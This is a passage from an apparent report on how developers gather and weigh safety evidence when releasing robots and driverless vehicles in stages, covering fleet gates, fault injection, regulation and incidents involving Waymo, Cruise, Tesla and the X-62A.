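Neither method can show the consequences of actions the robot never took. In shadow mode the old controller chooses the action aₜ, so the next state is δ(sₜ, aₜ) whatever the new policy outputs. Suppose a new policy for a delivery robot steers one centimetre too far left at each step. Over 50 steps, shadow mode records 50 small disagreements, because the old controller keeps the robot centred. If the new policy were in control, it might correct itself or end up half a metre off the path. Shadow mode also can't show how a pedestrian would have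 reacted, and a disagreement alone doesn't show which controller was right.

Developers can fill part of this gap by starting a simulation from a recorded moment and letting the new policy act in it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, adds simulated collisions of this kind to observed ones when it predicts a new version's collision rate. The prediction therefore depends on the simulator, including its model of how other people would have responded.

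### Operation with a safety operator

With a safety operator present, the policy's actions have real consequences, but the safety record measures the robot and the operator together. If the robot makes dangerous errors at a rate λ and the operator fails to correct a share m of them, then

rate of harm = λ·m.

A good supervised record is weak evidence about what happens after the operator leaves. Suppose one robot makes a dangerous error every 100 hours and its operator misses 1 in 50. A second robot makes one every 1,000 hours, but its operator has grown inattentive because so little happens, and misses 1 in 5. Both cause harm once in 5,000 hours on average. Without the operators, the first would cause harm every 100 hours and the second every 1,000.

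Counting the operator's interventions helps estimate λ, but a cautious operator also takes over when the robot would have coped. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) makes the same point about automatic monitors. A safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, so someone has to use the earlier data to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Developers can measure m more directly by injecting wrong commands on a closed site and timing the operator's reactions, although an operator who expects a test may be unusually alert.

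### Removing the operator and enlarging the fleet

Running the robot without an operator in a small domain is the first stage that tests it with only its automatic protections. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) describes a pilot stage that would keep driverless cars mainly to quiet residential areas in the evening, at up to 25 miles per hour and in fair weather or light rain or fog. These limits reduce the number of people exposed and the likely severity of a crash, but driving on quiet evenings provides little evidence about safety at rush hour.

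Enlarging the fleet exposes rare events and problems that occur only with many robots. For example, a network failure may stop the whole fleet at once, leaving more robots blocking corridors than the staff can move. If the developer enlarges the fleet and enters a new city in the same week, a rise in incidents will be hard to trace to either change.

### What a month without injuries proves

Twenty robots that each run 8 hours a day for 30 days accumulate 4,800 hours. If nobody is injured, the zero-failure bound from the physical trials gives a 95% upper limit on the injury rate of 3/4,800, or one injury per 1,600 hours. This assumes that injuries occur independently and at a constant rate.

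Showing an injury rate below 1 in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without an injury. The fleet runs 160 hours a day, so it would need 1,875 days, a little over five years. A thousand robots would need 38 days, but the developer would have to release all of them before having the evidence needed to justify releasing them.

A month without an injury mostly rules out very dangerous robots. If the true rate is one injury per 5,000 hours, 20 times the target, the chance of 4,800 hours without an injury is still 38%.

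The research organisation RAND made the best-known calculation of this kind, for road deaths. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. RAND found that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher (cited in Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Some claims would require hundreds of billions of miles, according to RAND's abstract, reprinted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. Google's cars covered 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015, which RAND reports was too little to compare them with human drivers on injuries or deaths.

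### Gates

A gate should state in advance how many hours of operation it requires, which events count, what limits apply, who decides, and what happens after a failure. Without these rules, a developer can wait for a month that happens to have no injuries and use it to pass the gate. A fleet that runs 4,800 hours a month and injures someone once every 1,600 hours on average has only a 5% chance of an injury-free month, but a 46% chance of at least one in 12 months. The gate should therefore count all the hours that the version has run, or use a sequential test.

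*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes evaluating a vehicle in two steps. If the vehicle breaks a fixed rule, the evaluation ends at once. Otherwise, assessors weigh the likelihood and severity of its remaining failures. The first step prevents a vehicle from making up for a forbidden act with a good average, and the second addresses risks that no simple rule covers.

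SFCTA's framework attaches numbers to five stages.

| Stage | Vehicles per 250,000 residents | Main limits | Minimum miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 100 | No public passengers | None |
| Driverless pilot | 50 | Evenings, up to 25 mph, no fares | 2 million with a safety driver |
| Commercial 1 | 100 | Evenings, up to 25 mph | 1 million driverless |
| Commercial 2 | 500 | Midday and evenings, up to 35 mph, outside the urban core | 2 million driverless |
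| Commercial 3 | 1,000 | Few besides fleet size | 5 million driverless |

The limit at every stage is 75 injuries per 100 million miles, the US average for human drivers. A single injury in the first 1 million miles puts a company above it. Applied strictly at that distance, the limit would stop 53% of fleets that are exactly as safe as the average driver and pass 22% of fleets that are twice as dangerous. The test is even weaker for deaths, because a fleet that kills at ten times the permitted rate would have about an even chance of covering 5 million miles without a death.

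Limits on frequent events are much easier to check. The first commercial stage allows 170 unplanned stops of more than 15 minutes per million miles, and 170 stops are enough to measure the rate to within about 15%. But a low rate of these stops does not show that a car seldom hits people.

SFCTA calls its thresholds placeholders and illustrates them with invented data. It also says the framework is mainly meant to limit the public's exposure to risk, not to prove safety statistically. Imperfect gates can still help limit that exposure, especially since a regulator could consider who caused a crash and send a company back a stage.

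### Comparing versions and rolling back

A developer can install a new version on part of the fleet and keep the old one on the rest, so that both run in the same weeks and weather. Assigning the versions at random prevents staff from giving the new one the easiest sites. Swapping versions between robots halfway through separates the effect of the software from the effect of a worn motor.

Suppose ten robots run each version for eight hours a day over 30 days, giving 2,400 hours per group, and the old version stalls once every 10 hours. If stalls are independent, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 27% in the stall rate. If injuries occur once every 100,000 hours, the expected number in each group is only 0.024, which is too few to compare the versions' injury rates. When both groups share a building, robots running the new version can also block a lift and delay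 those running the old one, which makes the difference between the versions look smaller than it is.

Rollback limits the damage from a bad version only if someone notices the fault quickly. If each robot runs eight hours a day, a fault that takes two days to detect affects 320 robot-hours in a fleet of 20 and 16,000 in a fleet of 1,000. Favarò and colleagues describe rollouts that spread gradually through the fleet under extra monitoring, with caps on total mileage and on how it is distributed among cities.

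The developer also has to test the rollback. An old policy may not work with a recalibrated camera or a new gripper, and a robot carrying a load has to reach a safe position before it changes software. If the old version has the same fault, the developer can instead bring back a safety operator or restrict the robot to a smaller domain.

### Testing the fallback controller

Salako and Muhammad describe a common layout in which a learned policy proposes a movement, a checker approves or rejects it, and a fallback controller takes over after a rejection. The robot needs its braking distance plus v·t to stop, where v is its speed and t is the time needed to detect the problem and switch controllers, so the checker must act while an obstacle is at least that far away. The delivery robot in the DriveFI example needs 2 metres to brake from 2 metres per second, so with a t of half a second the required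 distance is 3 metres. If an overloaded computer doubles t, the required distance rises to 4 metres, and a checker set to react at 3 metres would act too late.

Developers can test the takeover by injecting faults:

1. Freeze the policy's output, replace it with an extreme command, or stop the program.
2. Delay or cover the sensors that the checker uses.
3. Overload any computer or power supply that the policy and the checker share.
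4. Record when each fault took effect, when the checker reacted, and whether the robot reached a safe state in time.

The result is an estimate of coverage as Arlat and colleagues define it. If 300 realised faults produce no misses, the protection misses at most about 1%. For a policy that makes a dangerous error every 100 hours, waiting for 300 natural errors would take 30,000 hours. At that error rate, a 1% miss rate means at most about one uncorrected error in 10,000 hours, provided that the injected faults resemble the policy's real errors. That resemblance is doubtful for a learned policy, because a slightly misjudged distance leads to an ordinary-looking command that is harder to catch than a frozen output. Retraining can also change the kinds of error the policy makes, so the checker's coverage needs measuring again afterwards.

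Logs have to record missed dangers and false alarms separately. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four errors" does not show how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad found that even analyses meant to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such coarse data.

The safe state also depends on the robot. A wheeled robot can usually stop safely, but a walking robot that cuts its motors falls over, and an arm that freezes may leave a pan on the heat.

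### Approval modelled on drug trials

*Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (London and Danks, 2018) argues that regulators should approve self-driving vehicles much as they approve drugs, because both enter changing environments before anyone knows all the conditions under which they work. The proposed early phase uses simulation and closed sites to find where a vehicle fails. A transitional phase moves testing to real roads, starting in easy conditions and progressing to harder ones. A confirmatory phase measures reliability in ordinary use, at first under trained engineers, and monitoring continues after approval.

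They propose that the regulator approve a combination of hardware, software and intended conditions. A delivery truck that drives between a few depots would need a new assessment before serving every address in a city, even with identical software. They also consider "two million miles without an accident" fairly uninformative unless the company says where and in what conditions it drove them.

London and Danks accept that this would slow development and that other road users, unlike patients in a trial, have not consented to the experiment. They answer that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, and that a regulator with access to the data could at least stop it. In its *Comments for the Record*, the American Action Forum, a think tank, objects to approval before sale because it relies on predicting hazards. The alternative is to become good at recovering from unforeseen hazards.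 That seems reasonable for robots whose early failures block corridors, but much less so for robots whose early failures could kill people.

The analogy with drug trials is also weaker when the software changes. A drug is normally the same substance in each phase, while a developer may retrain a policy several times between stages.

Waymo's process is built around such changes. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company repeats its review before safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms. Favarò and colleagues, who work there, list twelve criteria:

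- System safety, cybersecurity, and verification of requirements
- Collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, and risk of severe injury
- Obstructing traffic, obeying road rules, and behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- Worst plausible consequences of software bugs, management of known risks, and monitoring in use

The specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board decides whether to release a version and how fast. No criterion formally outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release. The paper describes the method but omits the numerical targets, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular version should have passed.

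### Koopman's objection and the replies

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that neither accumulating miles nor deploying in phases can justify removing the driver. In the talk *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he says that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will" and that safety testing without a driver is itself unsafe. A clean month for the fleet of 20 robots shows only that the rate is below 1 in 1,600 hours, so anyone who needs 1 in 100,000 must have other reasons to expect the second month to be safe. For Koopman, those reasons come from engineering. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), given to a US congressional subcommittee, says that following the industry's own safety standards is the only viable way to get safety.

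One reply is that delay also leads to deaths. In Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what’s safe enough?*, Koopman suggests that cars should be perhaps ten times safer than the average driver, while forecasts by RAND researcher Nidhi Kalra's team suggest that releasing them when they are 10% safer could save some 500,000 lives. But this assumes that the cars really are 10% safer, and establishing so small a difference would take far more driving than RAND's 275 million miles. The argument also doesn't apply to a kitchen robot that replaces no dangerous activity.

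*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* describes another approach, in which a company releases a system before proving it safe and tracks accidents closely. If there are too many, the company quickly restricts the operating area and brings back safety drivers until it has fixed the problem. This limits how long a bad system stays in use, but some people may be hurt before the company can tell that the accident rate is too high.

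Bishop and colleagues offer a mathematical reply by asking a smaller question: how likely is the next period to pass without an accident? Let P be the probability, judged before release, that the robot has no fault that could cause one. If it does have such a fault, let x be the chance that it would have got through the past period anyway. For a future period k times as long as the past one, the chance of no accident is

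R = [P + (1 − P)·x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)·x].

Since x is unknown, the method uses the value that makes R smallest. When P is 0.9 and k is 5, that value is about 0.69 and R is 94%. When P is 0.92, R reaches 95%.

If P is 92%, a clean month with the 20 robots would justify 95% confidence that the next 24,000 hours of operation will also be clean. The same fleet would take 150 days to run those hours, but it would take only 15 days if the developer expanded it to 200 robots. If P is 50%, the same month would justify 95% confidence for only the next 960 hours, or six days for the original fleet.

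The method also helps to set how fast the fleet grows. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years, and then ten more arrive each month. With k at 5, the period covered by 95% confidence drops from ten years to about ten months when the deliveries begin. Starting deliveries at three vehicles a month for the first year keeps the period from falling below 15.4 months.

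Much of Koopman's point still holds, because most of the confidence comes from P, which the developer has to justify by engineering before the fleet starts operating. Bishop and colleagues think a high P is plausible for a simple safety monitor in a mine or factory, but generally not for a complex learned system on public roads. Under their basic method, a single accident leaves no confidence. They also suggest a variant that assumes a very low accident rate instead of none, but it needs continuing evidence from other sources to remain useful. Phased deployment can therefore limit risk when there are already good independent grounds for expecting safety, but it can't provide those grounds.

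### Whether evidence survives retraining

When developers retrain a policy often, they gather little evidence about each version. If the fleet of 20 robots receives a new policy every two weeks, each version runs for 2,240 hours, enough to bound its injury rate at about one injury per 750 hours. Developers therefore need to carry over evidence from earlier versions to make useful claims.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much operational evidence can carry over when the conditions change but the vehicle doesn't. Their example is a car that has been driven through one winter and will now be driven in summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. They also assume 80% confidence, before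 any driving, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 situations in each season.

After 200 summer situations without a failure, testers can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this to about 89.9%. Those winter situations have about the same effect as 120 more failure-free summer situations, and the benefit levels off as winter driving accumulates.

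A simpler calculation shows why greater confidence in the old version helps only up to a point. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the old version's injury rate is below 1 in 100,000 hours, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. Confidence that the new version meets the same limit may then be as low as 85%, because the two doubts can add up (5% + 10%). Complete certainty about the old version would raise that minimum only to 90%.

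The 90% is hardest to justify after retraining. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work, and weather statistics can't show whether new weights are safer. Developers can test both versions on the same recordings and injected faults, and search for cases in which only the new one fails. These tests find common regressions but can't rule out that a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours has doubled. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns more generally that uncertainty about a change often outweighs the evidence from old data, and that simply adding new data to old makes an estimate look more precise than it is.

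After a policy update, some earlier evidence remains more useful than the rest. The rates at which cameras get dirty or networks fail, and the results of braking tests with the same load, depend little on the policy's weights, but the policy's injury rate depends on them directly. A developer should therefore keep the fault rates, repeat the fault-injection tests, and return to a smaller stage unless there is good evidence that the new version is no worse.

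### Legal requirements

California law sets stages for testing and deploying autonomous vehicles but, as of August 2025, no numerical safety thresholds for moving between them. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission issues four permits for passenger services, depending on whether there is a safety driver and whether passengers pay. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority criticises both agencies for setting no minimum safety performance. Companies themselves certify that a vehicle can operate safely in its operating domain.

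The DMV had by then proposed requiring minimum test mileages and a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Expansion already requires approval. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asks the commission to accept an updated passenger safety plan after the DMV approved a larger operating domain in November 2025.

US federal law has indirectly limited some fleets by requiring an exemption for vehicles that don't meet federal safety standards. RAND describes exemptions that allowed sales of 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

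UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation that relies on a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. Connected Automated Driving's *Recommendations for a European Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Testing on Public Roads* proposes authorising tests in several stages and having a safety operator supervise them constantly.

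Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system for authorising automated vehicles and licensing their operators, which the government planned to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027. The Act's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it does not prescribe the five usual stages. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) recommends rules for low-speed automated vehicles to the transport department, but it is not law.

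Product and workplace safety rules generally cover robots in factories, warehouses and kitchens, but they do not require the robots to be released in stages. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an independent body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning, but this assessment takes place before sale. The stages and gates for these robots are therefore mostly up to the developer and the site owner.

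## Records of robots released in stages

Deployment records are observational evidence. The developer chooses where the robots work, in what weather and under whose supervision, and often which results to publish. A low accident rate may therefore come from a good controller or from easy conditions. The records can still reveal failures that earlier tests missed.

### A fighter aircraft flown by learned agents

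The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force rebuilt so that software can fly it. The work that led to its real dogfights began in 2020, when learned agents beat a human pilot in all five simulated fights. According to Defense News, those agents had not learned to obey safety rules, including the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

*ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes the next step. DARPA had planned a stage with smaller aircraft but skipped it, which saved a year or more. It could skip that stage because a safety pilot aboard the X-62A could take control, much as NASA's crew could switch off the research system on the NF-15B.

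The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. AFRL's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, and DARPA's agents flew close dogfights against simulated opponents. The agents flew a real aircraft, but it could not collide with an opponent because the opponents were simulated. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes and fly an updated agent within hours.

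DARPA had no major problems in these flights but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Its account doesn't quantify these differences, so outsiders can't use the flights to estimate how much simulation differs from real flight.

After more flights in April 2023, the X-62A met an F-16 with a human pilot in September. It flew defensively at first, then offensively, and finally made nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet of the F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives a speed of 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, the aircraft would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot would have had to act well before the closest point.

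The team made 21 flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or about 4,800 lines per flight. The pilots never used the safety switch in the dogfights, and officials declined to say how often the X-62A won. Even if all 21 flights had passed without a takeover, the 95% upper bound on the takeover rate would be 13% per flight, and that bound assumes the same software throughout. The flights are therefore good evidence that a crew can safely test agents that keep changing, but weak evidence about any one agent.

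### Waymo's expansion

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Its first comparison of this kind with human drivers, in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles.

Waymo's operating domain also grew. Public rides on freeways began in November 2025, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* (Knutsson, 2026). In August 2026, the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the passenger safety plan for a larger area in California and a new vehicle, the Ojai.

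Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, using the crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 crashes involving driverless cars that were serious enough for a police report. The table also includes a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, as described in ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*.

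| Analysis | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 85 to 99% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 82% fewer | 79 to 85% |
| Waymo, peer-reviewed | 56.7 million | Injury in a crash between vehicles at an intersection | 96% fewer | 87 to 99% |
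| IIHS | About 50 million | Reportable to police | 68% fewer | 59 to 75% |

The third interval comes from the study itself. The other three are calculated from the number of crashes as if the human rate were known exactly, so they are somewhat too narrow. The first row is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

Waymo's benchmark for injuries includes a correction for unreported crashes. Researchers estimate that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own vehicles. With this correction, Waymo's rate is 82% lower than the human rate. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

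IIHS and Waymo disagree more about individual cities than about the overall reduction. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. They count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo also adjusts the human rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The figure for any one city is therefore much less certain than the overall reduction.

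The injury figures somewhat overstate how safely Waymo's cars drive because, as the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes, a driverless car often has nobody aboard to be hurt. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, a measure that depends less on the number of passengers. The same article also notes that Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, so neither analysis measures the safety of the newer freeway service.

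The cars' behaviour helps most when they can avoid the crash themselves. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS findings, found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

Waymo's total is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure applies only if none of those miles involves a death, and Waymo's table counts deaths together with serious injuries. Waymo's miles also come from many versions of the software.

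### School buses

Recalls reveal faults that are not visible in the crash averages. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, covers 3,067 vehicles that could drive past a stopped school bus while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and move off. The older feature and the new prediction software may each have worked on their own, but together they caused cars to break a traffic law that protects children.

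Waymo released this version widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Waymo began updating cars with the fix 44 days later, on 5 November, and finished on 17 November. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, so cars with the fault drove up to 18 million miles. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report. No collisions resulted, but police issued 12 citations.

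Replay was well suited to catching this fault because both versions start from the same position, with the car stopped near a bus. The new version's command to move off would have obviously differed from the old version's output. The recordings would have needed stops long enough for the software to classify the car as being in the way.

The violations continued after the fix. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives the US accident investigation agency's preliminary findings on a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

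Testing the driving software alone would not have revealed this failure, because the wrong input came from a person. A tester could inject the same error by having the remote worker give a wrong answer at a simulated bus stop, then check whether the car still waits. A safer design might require a second confirmation whenever the worker's answer contradicts what the cameras show.

Austin's school district had by then documented 19 violations. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would meet the district's request to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off. This would have been a partial rollback, reducing the operating domain instead of restoring older software.

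In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had found came after the fix. The fix may still have reduced the rate, because Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, against at most 18 million with the original fault. If the rate per mile had stayed the same and NHTSA had counted incidents through June, about 85% would have come after the fix. A lower share, such as 60%, would mean the rate had fallen, and a higher one, such as 95%, would suggest it had risen. The public cannot tell which happened because NHTSA's filing hides the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

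Detection also varies from place to place. The bus in the January case carried cameras that record passing vehicles. A district without such cameras would report fewer violations even if the cars behaved the same way.

### Floods and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. It had therefore perceived the hazard but responded wrongly. Waymo narrowed the operating domain the same day by excluding places and weather with a higher risk of flooding, and later recalled 3,791 vehicles. SFist (2026) reports that Waymo also suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May because of extreme weather.

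A simulation could have tested this response without modelling water. The tester only has to tell the driving software that deep water lies ahead and check whether it stops the car under each speed limit.

The freeway failures were harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

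The 13 entries fall on only three days because cars with the same software met the same roadworks. If they were 13 independent events, the 95% interval for the expected number would be about 7 to 22, and the highest plausible rate would be about three times the lowest. Counting each day as one independent occasion gives an interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 for the expected number of occasions, which raises that ratio to about 14.

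Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. It also gave remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In another case, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing the traffic on purpose.

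California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the company's operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries, but it still had no permanent fix in late November.

Staff could have tested some of this on a closed site by laying out cones and driving a car towards them hundreds of times. The Bay Area cases suggest adding a second hazard, such as a slow truck in the open lane, because the software sometimes entered the closed lane to avoid another danger. An automated search could vary the cone spacing and the truck's position together. The return to freeways also shows why developers need to test a repair on layouts they did not use to design it.

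### A hidden police officer and a child

The second November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

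This resembles the covered-image fault from the simulation experiments. A tester could replay a scene where an officer directs traffic at an intersection, mask the officer at different moments after the signal, and check whether the car keeps obeying the last instruction. Random masking would rarely cover the officer at the right moment, so the timing of the mask matters more than its size.

A Waymo car's collision with a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 is harder to classify. NHTSA says that the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school and that Waymo reported minor injuries. Simulation can show how slowly the car would have had to approach to avoid the child, but a test would first need a rule for how slowly a car should drive past double-parked vehicles at a school, which simulation cannot provide.

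### Cruise and a fallback that caused harm

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, ran a driverless service in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her too. The software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

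Pulling over is normally a safe fallback, but here it did harm. Millions of ordinary miles would hardly ever have tested it, because it started only after a collision. Fault injection could have tested it directly. A tester would simulate an impact, give the software the wrong type of collision, and check whether the car moves while someone is touching or under it. A test with a dummy on a closed site would then show whether the sensors can detect a person there.

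### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors aboard and later removed the monitors from some cars. Its October 2026 safety report lists no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written partly with AI. The total excludes miles driven with a safety monitor aboard.

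With zero injuries in 3.11 million miles, the 95% upper limit for Tesla's driverless cars is about 0.96 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.67 would have a 12% chance of no injury over that distance, so the record does not show that Tesla's cars are safer than Waymo's. Tesla's cars also mostly keep to slow streets and parking lots. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* gives a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph in the 43 robotaxi reports filed with NHTSA.

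That fastest case complicates the claim of no injuries. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a car that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph in September 2026 with two riders aboard, one of whom claimed to have sought medical care. If a safety monitor was present, the trip would not count in Tesla's total. If no monitor was present, the claim of zero injuries holds only if Tesla rejects the rider's account.

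Crashes of Tesla's new two-seat Cybercab are recorded in two federal databases. Four of the first eight happened in the robotaxi service at 5 mph or less. The other four, including both crashes with injuries, involved test drivers using Tesla's driver-assistance system, and one of these cars was travelling at 53 mph. Tesla withheld the descriptions of these four crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell whether the software, the test driver or another motorist was at fault.

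UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* reports an analysis by the news site Electrek of five crashes that happened after a remote worker took control of the car. In one, the car had stopped and the safety operator could not get it moving. A remote worker then drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Testers could look for such problems on a closed site by delaying or blurring the remote driver's video.

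Tesla does not publish how often its remote workers intervene, so five crashes could come from 50 takeovers or 50,000. Each successful takeover also keeps a situation that the policy could not handle alone out of the crash record. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote workers give advice, which the car can reject, and had never driven its cars. The Austin school bus case shows that this advice can still determine what a car does.

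### Rates and the miles behind them

The incidents and miles used to calculate a rate must come from the same robots, places and dates. Carrier Management (2026) reports that IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. Some of the incidents are also near misses that no human driver would report to the police. The paper advises caution in comparing this figure with the human rate of about 2.1 crashes per million miles.

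Reports of human interventions often stop when they would be most useful. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers vehicles with testing permits and records when a safety driver took over. Once the driver is gone, remote assistance replaces part of the driver's role, but the takeover counts do not include it.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. This comparison can show which types make up an unusually large share of crashes, but not whether crashes are rare. In Waymo's data, rear-end collisions make up about 48% of the fleet's injury crashes and 17% of the human benchmark. Yet Waymo had only 88 rear-end injury crashes, about half as many as human drivers would have had over the same distance.

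A fleet's crash rate can also change with where it drives, even if it drives equally well. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If a fleet matches human drivers in both cities and does 90% of its miles in Phoenix, its overall rate is 2.43. If it later splits its miles equally, the rate rises to 4.33, and a regulator looking only at the total might order a rollback even though the driving hasn't worsened. Similarly, a company that starts in a city with a higher crash rate and expands to one with a lower rate would seem to improve.

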